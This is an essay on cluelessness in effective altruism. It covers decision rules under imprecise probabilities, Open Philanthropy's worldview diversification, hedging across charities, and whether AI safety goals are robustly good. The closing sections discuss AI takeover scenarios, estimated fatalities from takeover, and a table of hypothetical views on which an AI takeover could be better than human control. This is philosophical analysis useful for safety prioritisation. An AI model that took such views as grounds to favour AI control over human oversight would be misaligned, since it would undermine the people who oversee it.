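Past surprises are some evidence for the third premise. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2026, Ben West asked DiGiovanni for a clear case where a new consideration had reversed a verdict. DiGiovanni offered campaigns to get people to eat less beef as an example. These looked clearly good to many animal advocates until they realised that people might eat smaller animals instead, which takes more animals to produce the same amount of meat.

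West replied that he had known about this problem since his early days in the movement, and had probably read about it in a 2007 post. In his experience, effective altruists since 2016 had mostly refined their estimates of known considerations instead of discovering new ones. DiGiovanni answered that people are also partly unaware of a risk if they know of it vaguely but not how it would come about, and he counts past reversals in AI advocacy as examples. This makes his claim harder to test, because almost any case he describes as unawareness can also be described by critics as a bad estimate of a known risk. Another participant argued that the movement is too young to provide good evidence, and suggested looking at cases like gunpowder, which people developed while searching for eternal life.

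The premise also needs a threshold for how coarse is too coarse. Jim Buhler imagines a series of choices that starts with whether to press a button that would certainly make humanity vanish. Someone who is sure that extinction would be bad can justify not pressing it, however little they know about the rest of the future. Each choice is slightly less clear than the one before. For example, stopping an attack that humanity would probably have survived might leave humanity less prepared for the next one. The series goes on to realistic choices, such as whether to try to persuade the US government to take nuclear risks more seriously. The character who defends cluelessness thinks verdicts stop being justified before that point, but can't say exactly where.

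### Which functions belong in the set

A donor can avoid DiGiovanni's conclusion if she can defend a representor so narrow that all its functions agree. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill took this approach in 2021, doubting that any reasonable representor includes a function under which $100 spent on reducing risks from AI saves only 0.001 lives in expectation. DiGiovanni replied that they underestimated how easily such spending could backfire. His case study of an AI safety project includes estimates under which the project does harm.

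This disagreement is partly about what qualifies a function for the set. A question in *AMA*, marked as posted for the AI model Claude, distinguished two standards. The first includes every function that the evidence doesn't rule out. Under this standard, the foundation must include P6 unless it can show that the three projects won't do slight harm, and hardly any verdict will be unanimous. The second includes a function only if there is a positive reason to take it seriously. The foundation could then ignore P6 until someone described a believable way for C to do harm.

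An example from the philosopher James Joyce tests these standards. An urn contains coins with a black side and a grey side, and for every coin biased towards grey there is one equally biased towards black. Someone draws a coin and tosses it. The coin could have almost any bias, but Joyce says the probability of grey should be exactly one half, because the possible biases are symmetric. The question was why, if symmetry gives a precise answer here, it should not also give one for the catch-all.

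DiGiovanni accepted Joyce's answer but said that his own standard was neither of the two standards. He recommends setting probabilities as an ordinary Bayesian would, and including all the candidates whenever the choice among them seems arbitrary. General reasons, such as biases in how people discover new considerations, are enough for him to reject symmetry for the catch-all, even without a specific pair of unmatched possibilities.

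The questioner then asked whether these general reasons justify only a limited range of values for the catch-all. If undiscovered effects could change C's value by at most half a unit under each of the original five functions, C would still be worth at least half a unit under all of them, so it would remain better than doing nothing. If they could change it by two units, C could be worse than doing nothing under at least one function. DiGiovanni's conclusion therefore requires him to show both that the catch-all is not perfectly symmetric and that it could outweigh the known advantages. He thinks it could for effects over centuries, since undiscovered considerations might overturn our whole picture of the future.

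The set may also lack a precise boundary. *Should you go with your best guess?* suggests that real beliefs are vaguer than any set of functions. If it is unclear whether P6 belongs in the foundation's set, it is also unclear whether maximality excludes doing nothing.

### Preference by degree

DiGiovanni's argument was the subject of an essay competition on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2026. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that the competition attracted 76 entries. The judges, Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, gave first prize to Elliott Thornley and joint second prizes to Magnus Vinding and an author writing as Impartial Partially. They withheld a larger prize of up to $50,000 because no essay had significantly changed their minds. All three judges had helped develop the case for cluelessness, so this outcome is only weak evidence that the case is sound.

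Vinding's target was maximality, which other entries listed in EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) also attacked. He objected that a tiny change in one function can change the verdict completely. If C were worth 0.01 under P6, maximality would exclude doing nothing. If C were worth −0.01, it would not. Vinding proposed treating preference as a matter of degree, and gave this formula as an illustration:

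degree to which X is better than Y = (midpoint of X − midpoint of Y) ÷ (half-width of X + half-width of Y)

The midpoint and half-width describe an option's range of expected values. Adding P6 widens C's range from [1, 2] to [−1, 2]. N is always worth zero, so an option's score against N is its midpoint divided by its half-width.

| Option | Range with P6 | Midpoint | Half-width | Score against N without P6 | Score against N with P6 |
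|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −60 to 100 | 20 | 80 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | −3 to 12 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | −1 to 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.33 |

C's score falls from 3 to 0.33, while B's stays at 0.6. Vinding counts any unanimous verdict as a full preference of degree 1, so on his scale C falls from 1 to 0.33. The foundation still has some reason to prefer each of the three projects to doing nothing. If C's value under P6 changed from 0.01 to −0.01, its score would fall only from 1.01 to 0.99.

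A ranks above B in a direct comparison, even though B has the highest score against N, because the formula always ranks the project with the higher midpoint first. A ranks above B only to a degree of 15.5/87.5, or about 0.18. Ranking by midpoints is equivalent to using the Hurwicz rule with equal weights, so it also depends only on the extremes. A single function can greatly change the ranking. If one function valued A at −200, A's midpoint would drop to −50 and A would rank last. Vinding doesn't insist on midpoints and expects that someone will find a better formula.

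Mogensen was unsure how to interpret a graded preference. Maximality is a rule for deciding whether someone should prefer one option to another, and that question seems to need a yes or a no. Vinding replies that reasons and evidence come in degrees, so a verdict based on them can too.

Clifton's main worry was that the ends of the ranges can't be set precisely. Suppose bednets have a direct benefit of 1 and long-run effects between −50 and 50. The total lies between −49 and 51, so its midpoint is 1 and bednets score 0.02 compared with doing nothing. If the lowest long-run effect is −53 instead, the midpoint falls to −0.5 and the score becomes negative. Nobody can estimate effects over centuries accurately enough to choose between −50 and −53. The formula is more useful when the ranges are clearly lopsided, as Vinding thinks they are for research that improves our estimates and for building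 up money and people for later use. DiGiovanni objects that these plans also have large side effects that nobody can estimate. Vinding replies that they weaken the case for a plan without removing it.

Clifton also pointed out that the formula violates independence, the principle that adding the same background to two options shouldn't change which is better. Suppose the future without any project is worth 1,000 under P5, −1,000 under P6 and 0 under the other functions. B's total then ranges from −1,002 to 997, with a midpoint of −2.5, and C's ranges from −1,001 to 1,001, with a midpoint of 0. C now beats B, although the difference between the two projects is the same as before under every function.

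One way to avoid this is to compare two options by the midpoint of the range of differences between them. B minus C ranges from −4 to 10, with a midpoint of 3, so B wins whatever the background. But as Clifton acknowledged, this version can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose three options are worth (1, 1, −2), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, 0, 0) under three functions. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with a midpoint of 0.5. Clifton was not sure that a graded preference has to avoid such cycles.

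### Options that are best under no function

In the winning essay, Thornley accepts sets of probability functions but denies that they leave every action equally defensible. Suppose there are two functions, and one option has an expected value of 4 under both, written (4, 4). The alternatives are worth (10, 0) and (0, 10). No option is better than another under both functions, so maximality allows all three. But tossing a fair coin to choose between (10, 0) and (0, 10) has an expected value of 5 under each function. Someone who prefers any option that is better under every function should therefore prefer the coin toss to (4, 4), which contradicts DiGiovanni's claim that no such preference is ever justified.

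The same argument applies to the coin bets in Troffaes's example, where maximality allowed a sure payment of 2.35. A lottery with an 80% chance of the mixed bet and a 20% chance of the tails bet is worth 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, so once the lottery is available, maximality excludes the sure payment.

Thornley relies on a general result. If a representor includes all averages of its members, and some technical conditions hold, then any option that is not best under any of its functions loses to some lottery. Without the averages, the result can fail. For example, an option worth (6, 6) is not best under either of the two original functions, but no lottery between (10, 0) and (0, 10) beats it under both, because it is best under an equal average of the two.

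Thornley concludes that it is wrong to choose an option that is best under no probability function, and permissible to choose one that is uniquely best under some function. A person can follow this advice by maximising expected value with the probabilities they would give if forced to name numbers. As Thornley says, this is almost where the discussion began. Pettigrew and his co-authors reached a similar point when they found that people who use the Liberal rule often have to commit to one function.

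Thornley's main real-world example is a $5 donation to Make-A-Wish. He suggested that no amount of reflection could show it to be better than both a $4.99 and a $5.01 donation, and that $5 is therefore never the best option. A commenter noticed that this shows only that $5 isn't uniquely best, since all three amounts might be equally good. Thornley conceded that his test fails. A donor has to ask directly whether reflection could show $5 to be one of the best options, and that question is much harder to answer.

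The advice does not help the foundation once P6 is in its set. A is uniquely best under P1, B under P4, C under P5 and N under P6, so all four options pass. Clifton called being best under one function a very thin form of support, because the same option can be terrible under another. For someone who works at a relatively responsible AI company, for example, staying might be best under one function but terrible under another, where the better choice is to leave and campaign for a pause in AI development. He would not let such weak support override other moral considerations. Thornley agrees that a person who is unsure which moral theory is right may sometimes choose an option that his rule forbids.

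Clifton also doubted that anyone has to prefer the coin toss. Before the coin lands, the toss is better than (4, 4) under both functions. Afterwards the person will have either (10, 0) or (0, 10), and neither is better than (4, 4) under both, so they know in advance that their preference will disappear however the coin lands. Thornley can reply that his advice never requires anyone to choose a lottery, since a lottery cannot be uniquely best under any function. But he still needs the preference for lotteries to justify excluding other options.

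### Judging effects person by person

*Impartial Partially* defended a form of bracketing, which means basing a decision only on the consequences one isn't clueless about. In the bottom-up version, the decision-maker asks whether an action is better or worse for each person, ignores everyone for whom the answer is unclear, and adds up the effects on everyone else. In the top-down version, the decision-maker finds the largest group of people for whom the action is clearly better or worse overall, and decides based on the effects on that group.

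The two versions can disagree even when every function gives the same total. Suppose an action takes 5 units from Ann, gives 20 to either Ben or Cal, and takes 5 from the other. The probability that Ben gets the 20 could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. The total effect is a gain of 10 in either case. But Ben's expected gain lies between −2.5 and 17.5, and so does Cal's, so it is unclear whether the action is good for either of them. The top-down version supports the action because the total is clearly positive. The bottom-up version rejects it because Ann is the only person for whom the expected effect is clearly good or bad, and she loses.

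DiGiovanni found the essay's case for the bottom-up version persuasive, since altruists care about particular people, not an abstract total. Mogensen was less convinced because the result depends on how we identify people. If we use the name "Twiggy" for whichever of Ben and Cal gains 20 units, the action is certainly good for Twiggy. The other man and Ann each certainly lose 5, so the clear effects now add up to a gain of 10, and the bottom-up version supports the action.

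DiGiovanni doubts that even the best version of bracketing would give a verdict on bednets. Giving to the Against Malaria Foundation seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and he is clueless about how these effects balance out.

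## Dividing resources among worldviews

Most of the rules discussed so far judge one action at a time, but a donor with a large budget can fund several. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky 2016) describes the grantmaker Open Philanthropy's policy of putting significant resources behind each worldview that the organisation found highly plausible.

He used "worldview" for a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. One worldview favours proven charities for the global poor, another helping farm animals, and another preventing global catastrophes. People with different worldviews may disagree about facts, morality, or method, such as how far to trust a calculation that relies on many guesses, and these disagreements are often hard to separate.

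Karnofsky began with the case against spreading the money. GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that corporate campaigns spared more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen's life is 25% better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of 200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 hen-years. That is 10,000 times as many years per dollar as the malaria charity provides.

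A donor who values a human year 100 times as much as a hen year should still find the campaigns 100 times better, while one who gives hens no value should find the campaigns worthless. Few sets of values make the two charities similarly good. A donor who wants the highest expected value therefore seems forced to choose one, and even a 1% chance that hens matter as much as people would favour the campaigns.

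### Reasons to spread the money

Karnofsky's main reason for dividing money among worldviews was that it has diminishing returns. He guessed that once a field like farm animal welfare received tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times the money would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose a funder has ten equal sums and ten causes, each favoured by a different worldview. The first sum given to a cause does 5 units of good if it is the best cause and 1 unit if it is any other. Putting all ten sums into the best cause would do 10 units of good, while giving one sum to each cause would do 5 + 9 = 14 units.

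Spreading resources does more good only if the best cause is not too far ahead. If that cause does k units of good with the first sum, concentrating does 2k and spreading does k + 9, so concentrating is better once k exceeds 9. Karnofsky accepts this limit. His own uncertainty, which he compares to cluster thinking, leads him to treat the plausible worldviews as roughly similar in expected value.

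Diminishing returns would also lead someone with one probability function and one set of values to spread her money, so this argument for diversification doesn't depend on robustness. If spending ten times as much on a cause always did twice as much good, she would do best by giving 10/19 of the budget (about 53%) to the best cause and about 5% to each of the others.

A different argument treats the worldviews as people with different values. Suppose one of ten such people will become vastly richer than the rest, and each has an equal chance of being that person. If the rich person spends everything on her own cause, she achieves 2 units of good by her standards and the others get none by theirs. If she divides the money evenly among their causes, each person gets 1 unit by their own standards. Before they know who will be rich, each expects 0.2 units if they don't agree to share and 1 unit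 if they do, so they should all agree to share. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets and promise to split the winnings.

Karnofsky's other reasons for diversifying are practical. A funder with expert staff in several fields can act quickly if its opinions change. It can also help donors who share its general approach but disagree with it about animals or the distant future. And it can test its own judgement better, because it is more likely to have a success to learn from. If it backs ten unrelated long shots that each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. Karnofsky cautions that a funder's bets are never fully unrelated, because the same people choose them. He recommends diversification for large funders, but not for an individual who gives $100,000 a year or for someone confident that one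 cause is far better than the rest.

### Setting the shares

In a 2018 update on its priorities, Open Philanthropy proposed dividing its capital into "buckets", each with its own standard for judging grants. It named three main worldviews:

- The long-termist worldview judges grants by how much they improve the odds of a good long-run future for civilisation.
- The near-termist, human-centric worldview judges them by how much they help people over a shorter period, and gives animals no weight.
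- The near-termist, animal-inclusive worldview covers the same period but gives most of the relevant fish, birds and mammals at least 1% of the weight of a human.

The alternative was to score every grant in one unit, but the choice of unit can decide the result. Suppose a donor sees a 90% chance that a human life matters as much as 100 chicken lives and a 10% chance that it matters as much as a billion. If she measures in human lives, a chicken is worth about 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 human lives on average, so one human counts for about 111 chickens. If she measures in chicken lives, one human is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,000,000,000, or about 100 million chickens. Open Philanthropy found measuring in human lives more intuitive but knew of no clear principle for choosing it.

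Comparing all grants in a single unit can also exclude some that seem obviously worthwhile. The 2018 update describes a hypothetical case in which hen campaigns do as much good per dollar as improving 5 years of human life, while ordinary health charities improve 0.002 years. A treatment for a rare disease then becomes available that would improve 2 years per dollar, 1,000 times as much as the ordinary charities. A funder using one unit would reject it in favour of the hen campaigns, but a funder with a separate bucket for human welfare would pay for it.

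The update proposes giving more money to worldviews that staff find more credible and to those with more at stake. It calls an equal split, the simplest option, "blunt and unprincipled". For example, a worldview with a 20% chance of being right might deserve more than 20% of the money if its best grants would do 1,000 times as much good as the alternatives if that worldview is right. The update also considers deals between imaginary representatives of the worldviews. For instance, the long-termist might receive extra money if the risk that civilisation collapses within a century turns out to be high, and give some up if it is low.

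Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least 50% of its capital for long-termist work. It planned about 10% for "straightforward charity", which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations. It also planned at least $50 million a year each for policy and scientific research. These figures were tentative, and the funders would make the final decision.

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. When it announced the change, it said that its programme areas were becoming funds that other donors could support, and that philanthropy has no single measure of impact (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its current guide, *Worldview Diversification*, discusses the practice as part of the organisation's advice to donors who want help dividing their money across its portfolio.

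One year's spending is a poor guide to how much weight a funder gives a worldview. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving committed $175 million for 2026 to GiveWell's recommendations, and it later raised this to $1 billion. It calls the increase a one-off surge and attributes it to the growth it expects in future funding for such work.

### A parliament of worldviews

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has built an online Moral Parliament tool that makes this kind of division explicit. Users give each worldview delegates in proportion to their confidence in it, specify how well projects do by each worldview's standards, and choose a rule for turning the delegates' views into a budget.

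An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Delegates with a long-term worldview hold 60 of 100 seats, and delegates with a near-term worldview hold the other 40. Together they have $10 million to spend. The table shows how much good each group thinks $1 million would do.

| Project | Long-term delegates | Near-term delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid defence | 10 | 0 |
| Bednets | 0 | 10 |
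| Pandemic preparedness | 8 | 7 |

If the larger group decides everything, asteroid defence gets the whole budget. If each group spends its own share, asteroid defence gets $6 million and bednets get $4 million. By their own standards, the long-term delegates then achieve 60 units and the near-term delegates 40. But if they spent all $10 million on pandemic preparedness, the long-term delegates would achieve 80 units and the near-term delegates 70, so both groups do worse by keeping their budgets separate.

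The delegates can reach this compromise by bargaining. Under the Nash bargaining rule, they choose the budget that maximises the product of the two groups' gains, with each gain raised to the power of that group's share of the seats. Here they put everything into pandemic preparedness, whether failed talks would leave them with nothing or with separate budgets.

Adding up the scores, weighted by seats, gives the same answer here, with 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 7 = 7.6 for pandemic preparedness, 6 for asteroid defence and 4 for bednets. But if the near-term delegates used a unit one tenth the size, their scores of 10 and 7 would become 100 and 70, and bednets would beat pandemic preparedness by 40 to 32.8. The change of unit does not affect the result of Nash bargaining, because it multiplies every product by the same number.

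### Approval, separate budgets and hedges

A funder can take several worldviews or models into account in three ways. The foundation choosing among A, B and C could fund something that everyone approves of, such as C, which is better than doing nothing under all five of its original probability functions. It could give supporters of each function a fifth of the money to spend on their favourite project. Or it could hedge by combining projects so that the portfolio is better than doing nothing under every function, even if the individual projects are not.

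Suppose the foundation finds a new project, D, which does well where A does badly. (It is unrelated to the D in the earlier example about regret.)

| Option | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 10 | −20 | −60 |
| D | −30 | −10 | 5 | 25 | 70 |
| 50% A, 50% D | 35 | 15 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 60% A, 40% D | 48 | 20 | 8 | −2 | −8 |

A and D each do harm under two functions. If half the money does half the good, and neither project affects the other, splitting the money evenly between A and D has a positive expected value under all five functions. The split is also better than C under every function, so maximality now excludes C as well as doing nothing.

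Separate budgets would not produce this hedge. A is the best project under P1, P2 and P3, and D is the best under P4 and P5, so five equal budgets put 60% of the money into A and 40% into D. That combination does harm under P4 and P5, even though the supporters of those functions spent their shares as they wished. A mixture of A and D is positive under every function only if A's share is between about 23% and 54%.

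Someone with a single probability function has no reason to hedge in this way. If she weights the five functions equally, A is worth 14, D 12, and the even split 13, so she should fund only A. Hedging appeals to people who cannot justify such weights.

To build the hedge, the foundation has to know which functions each project fails under, not just how badly it might fail. If D's values came in the opposite order (70, 25, 5, −10, −30), its best and worst cases would not change, but the even split would lose 15 units under P4 and 45 under P5. Combining projects also can't prevent a loss under a function where they all fail. If A loses 5 units and D loses 4 under a sixth function, every mixture of the two loses between 4 and 5.

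### Offsetting harm to animals

*Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* (Michael St. Jules, 2020) applies this idea to charities that may help one group and harm another. For example, a health charity for people in poverty may increase the number of farmed animals, because the people it helps may eat more meat. St. Jules gives each project a range of expected effects on humans, farmed animals and wild animals. In his invented example, a donor spends 1 unit on a health project, 4 on farmed animals and 5 on wild animals. The table shows the lowest value in each range.

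| Spending | Humans | Farmed animals | Wild animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit on health | 100 | −300 | −50 |
| 4 units on farmed animals | −40 | 400 | −400 |
| 5 units on wild animals | −50 | −50 | 500 |
| Total | 10 | 50 | 50 |

Each project might harm at least one group, but the portfolio has a positive expected effect on all three. St. Jules considers it irrational to choose a portfolio when another is at least as good on every plausible worldview and better on some. He also favors portfolios that are better than doing nothing on every worldview, but regards this more as a personal preference.

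In the comments, a reader named Nicolas pointed out that if the effects on the three groups can be added together, one of the projects must already be better than doing nothing. In this example, the wild animal project has a worst case of 100 − 10 − 10 = 80 per unit of spending, so spending ten units on it would guarantee 800, compared with 110 for the portfolio. St. Jules agreed but replied that a donor may have no justified scale for comparing species, and so cannot add the effects. He also noted that his method assumes the worst happens to every group at once. This can understate a portfolio's guaranteed value, because two projects might each be worth anything from −1 to 2 but always add up to exactly 1.

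Another reader applied the method to real charities. On pessimistic assumptions, preventing a death from malaria adds 60 years of human life, and 10 more animals are farmed at any time during those years, for a total of 600 animal-years of farming. The reader guessed that giving a dollar to The Humane League, an animal charity, does as much good as preventing one animal-year of farming. Offsetting the harm would then take $600, about a fifth of the cost of saving the life, so a donor could give $5 to malaria prevention for every $1 to The Humane League.

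St. Jules liked the approach but thought the calculation should include the person's descendants and changes in what they eat. He also worried that campaigns against cages might do more harm than good in the short term, because more hens die on cage-free farms. If so, the donation meant to offset the harm would add to it. The reader conceded that calling the combination "robustly better" had perhaps been too loose.

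### Objections to dividing the money

The size of each share can depend on how a donor divides up the worldviews, just as a count of models depends on how the models are divided. Open Philanthropy began with four worldviews, which differ in whether they include animals and whether they focus on the near or the long term. Two are long-termist, so four equal shares would give long-termist work half the money. Open Philanthropy then suggested treating those two as one because they recommend almost the same grants. With three equal shares, long-termist work would get a third.

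Shares based on credence avoid this problem, because the probability of the merged worldview is the sum of the two original probabilities. But someone who can't justify a precise probability for the effects of bednets may find it no easier to justify one for long-termism.

Grants from separate budgets can also work against each other. Those that save human lives may increase demand for meat and undo some of the animal welfare grants' gains, and St. Jules thinks that organisations devoted to a single cause tend to neglect such conflicts. Open Philanthropy responds by looking for deals like the one over pandemic preparedness, which requires knowing how each bucket's grants affect the goals of the others. In its 2018 update, it acknowledged that its approach to identifying deals was still unsettled.

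A long-termist may object that diversification favours near-term work with measurable results. Several of its practical benefits, such as quick feedback and motives that outsiders easily understand, come mainly from such work. If long-term grants do far more good, reserving 10% for straightforward charity gives up a lot of good. Open Philanthropy replies that it wants only enough straightforward charity to show a serious commitment, and that a funder without visible results can't tell whether its judgement is any good. The point about judgement is weaker for long-term grants, because success in getting hens out of cages is little evidence of skill at predicting effects centuries away.

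For a clueless donor, the main difficulty is that she may not know whether a bucket's own grants do more good than harm in the long run. The near-termist buckets avoid this by leaving out most long-run effects. The 2018 update suggests that they might count only benefits that someone could in principle observe within about 50 years. This is consistent for a donor who sets later effects aside because of her values or because she distrusts speculation. But a donor who believes that all consequences matter still has to consider the later ones, whichever bucket the money comes from.

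A donor can't ignore long-run effects when spending a long-termist bucket. If a grant improves the odds of a good future under some of the probability functions in the donor's representor and worsens them under others, giving the bucket a larger share increases both the possible benefit and the possible harm. The agreement among ten people has the same weakness, since a promised share of the money is valuable to someone only if she knows which causes serve her values.

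One reader told St. Jules that they couldn't think of any intervention that was definitely positive in the long term. He replied that his example only requires each project to have a positive expected effect on at least one group, and that donors could extend the example to groups in the far future. The reader then asked whether any project meets this condition for the very far future. Elsewhere in the comments, St. Jules accepted that a donor may be too clueless to find any portfolio that is positive on every plausible worldview, and said he would normally consider it a good option to keep looking.

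Open Philanthropy's long-termist bucket relies mainly on the claim that reducing the risk of global catastrophes improves the long-run future. If a donor's representor includes probability functions under which this claim is false, she could try to hedge with a second project that does well under those functions. But she would have to know which functions they are, and what would improve the long-run future if they were right.

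## Whether the goals of AI safety are good on every reasonable view

A long-termist donor who funds AI safety assumes that its goals are good and that her grants advance them without doing greater harm elsewhere. DiGiovanni's 2025 note for the Center on Long-Term Risk separates these assumptions, using a framework he credits to Anni Leskelä. An intervention aims to change a target variable, such as the chance that AI systems take over the world. It has outcome robustness if moving that variable in the intended direction would be good on balance. It has implementation robustness if it does move the variable that way, without side effects that outweigh the benefit.

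DiGiovanni draws this as a diagram, with one arrow from the intervention to the target variable and another from the target variable to the total value of the world. In the ideal case, we know whether each effect is positive or negative, and there are no other arrows. The plan can fail in three ways. Success on the target might lower total value, the intervention might push the target the wrong way, or it might do harm through another variable.

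Outcome robustness concerns only how the target affects total value. Three common targets in AI safety are the chances of AI takeover, of human extinction, and of a few people or a hostile group using AI to hold power permanently. Takeover here means that AI systems whose goals conflict with their developers' intentions seize effectively all power.

### People alive today

For people now alive, lowering any of these chances looks good. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives a rough guess that a takeover would kill about half of them, with a 25% chance that nobody would survive. The guess is no higher because keeping humans alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so even slight concern for people might be enough for the AIs to spare them. One reader put the chance of such concern at no more than 10–15%. On either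 estimate, a takeover would be disastrous for people now alive.

Most people would also lose if a small group seized power permanently, because their safety and freedom would depend on that group's goodwill. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists AI takeover among its "grand challenges", meaning developments that could significantly change the expected value of the future. A lasting totalitarian regime would also fit that definition, and both would matter even to someone who cares only about the next few decades.

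Very different moral theories support these goals. A utilitarian wants to prevent suffering and the loss of years of life, and a defender of rights objects to killing people or ruling them without their consent. Even among people who think the world would be better without humans, almost none would kill anyone to bring that about.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, accepts much higher risks on behalf of the living than most people would. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and that a successful launch would extend this to 1,400 years by curing ageing. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when 1,400(1 − x) is more than 40, so when x is below about 97%. He presents this as a simple first model that leaves out future generations.

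But Bostrom's argument also gives living people a strong reason to want a lower risk. With the launch date fixed, cutting the risk from 20% to 10% raises life expectancy from 1,120 to 1,260 years. Safety work may take time, though. If the same cut required a ten-year delay, and people kept dying at a constant rate of one in 40 a year, about 22% would die while waiting. Life expectancy would fall to about 990 years.

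*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models the benefit of AI as faster growth in consumption, finds that much less risk is acceptable. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer, the highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction is about 0.0028%. The two analyses differ on whether the risk is worth taking, but in both, a lower chance of extinction is better if nothing else changes.

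### Counting everyone who might ever live

Someone who gives all consequences equal weight also has to count future people, and people now alive are a tiny part of that total. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint about whether the future will be good or bad, compares the roughly 4 × 10¹¹ years of life that extinction would take from people now alive with the 10¹⁶ years that people might live in the future. The first number is 0.004% of the second. Moral theories that agree the deaths would be bad can therefore disagree about whether extinction would be bad overall.

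The table gives invented total values for four futures on four views. An empty universe is worth zero.

| View | Broad human control | Rule by a few | AI takeover | Extinction, nothing after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free societies do well | 100 | −5 | 1 | 0 |
| AI minds flourish | 100 | 20 | 150 | 0 |
| Suffering dominates | −20 | −60 | −10 | 0 |
| Free rivalry ends badly | 5 | 20 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose an intervention makes one of the last three futures less likely and broad human control more likely by the same amount. Preventing AI takeover is then good on the first and fourth views and bad on the other two. Preventing extinction is bad only if suffering dominates, and preventing rule by a few is bad only if free rivalry ends badly. None of the three goals is good on all four views, so whether any of them is good on every reasonable view depends on which of the four are reasonable.

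The value of preventing an AI takeover also depends on what happens instead. If free societies do well, preventing a takeover gains 99 units when broad human control follows, but loses 6 when a small group takes power.

### Extinction

The case for preventing extinction usually assumes that future lives will be good on average. *Axiological Cluelessness* drops that assumption. It argues that if we know nothing about the distant future, we should treat good and bad futures as equally likely, which makes the expected value of the far future zero. The preprint then reassesses a $250 billion programme to prevent pandemics. When only people now alive are counted, just one of six estimates has the programme saving a year of life for less than $100, GiveWell's figure for its top charities. If the chance of a good future is 50.1%, most of the estimates fall below $100.

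According to the preprint, this low threshold suggests that preventing extinction is fairly robust to doubts about the future, provided the future population is large. But the verdict is also very sensitive to the probability that the future is good. In a simplified version, the 10¹⁶ future years are all good with probability p and otherwise all equally bad, so their expected value is (2p − 1) × 10¹⁶. That is fifty times what the living have at stake if p is 50.1%, and the same amount counts against survival if p is 49.9%. Including the living lowers the break-even point only from 50% to 49.998%. A donor whose representor contains probabilities from 45% to 60% therefore reaches no verdict on whether the total is positive or negative.

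Optimists can narrow that range with evidence that life expectancy has risen, fewer children die of infectious disease, and most people seem to find their lives worth living. Pessimists point to farmed and wild animals, to digital minds that may not resemble us, and to the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Sentience Institute lists many arguments on both sides, including a pair about whether the beings who can suffer will also have power. If they do, they can protect themselves, but if they are more like today's farmed animals, growth could multiply their suffering.

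The verdict also depends on how much weight suffering gets. Some philosophers think that no amount of happiness can make up for enough extreme suffering. On that view a long future looks bad even if nearly everyone in it is happy, because it will probably contain some lives of torment. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on the weight of suffering* argues that such a view need not make extinction desirable all things considered, because people can combine it with other values and can object to how an extinction happens.

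A related view holds that we have reason not to create miserable people but no reason to create happy ones. It seems to imply that any future with some miserable people is worse than no future. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen draws on his own argument that this asymmetry does not support ending procreation.

People who agree on the probabilities and values can still disagree about whether survival is better than extinction, because their attitudes to risk differ. Suppose survival has a 60% chance of leading to a future worth 10 and a 40% chance of leading to one worth −10, so its expected value is 2. If extinction is worth 0, survival is better on expected value. But a cautious rule that raised the weight on the bad future to 55% would value survival at −1, making extinction better. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction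 rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew challenges the longtermist assumption that morality requires maximising expected goodness.

The future may have no expected value to maximise. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, discusses a gamble whose possible outcomes contribute 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on to its expected value. Added in that order, the terms approach 0.69. Repeatedly adding one positive term and then four negative ones gives zero, and other orders can give any total. Because the total depends on the order, the gamble has no expected value. Wilkinson argues that our evidence about the distant future plausibly supports a prospect that lacks an expected value for the same reason.

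If he is right, an impartial person who adds up all value and relies only on expected value can't rank any two actions, even preventing extinction and doing nothing. He thinks a stronger version of expected value theory can restore the comparisons. So the problem is a reason to doubt the usual calculation, but not a reason to conclude that survival has no value.

How bad human extinction would be also depends on what comes after humans. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* points out that other species, aliens or AI systems might replace us. Extinction would be worse than it first appears if wild animals suffer more than they enjoy life and only humans could ever help them, but less bad if humans would spread that suffering to other planets.

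### Human or AI control

The case for preventing AI takeover seems not to depend on whether the future is good, but it does depend on whether the future would be better under human control than under AI control. *Axiological Cluelessness* quotes Greaves and MacAskill's argument that a long-lasting civilisation may exist whether humans or AIs control it, so AI safety work can improve that civilisation even if its existence is worse than nothing. For example, if the future is worth −2 under human control and −10 under AI control, preventing a takeover gains 8 units. If the values are swapped, it loses 8.

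The best reason to favour human control is that a very good future may be hard to reach by accident. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that without serious, coordinated effort, only a narrow range of likely futures would capture most of the possible value. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) adds that a narrow target can still be easy to hit when someone aims at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aeroplanes are common because engineers design them. Humans who stay in control can aim at a very good future, whereas AI systems pursuing an unrelated goal would reach one only by luck.

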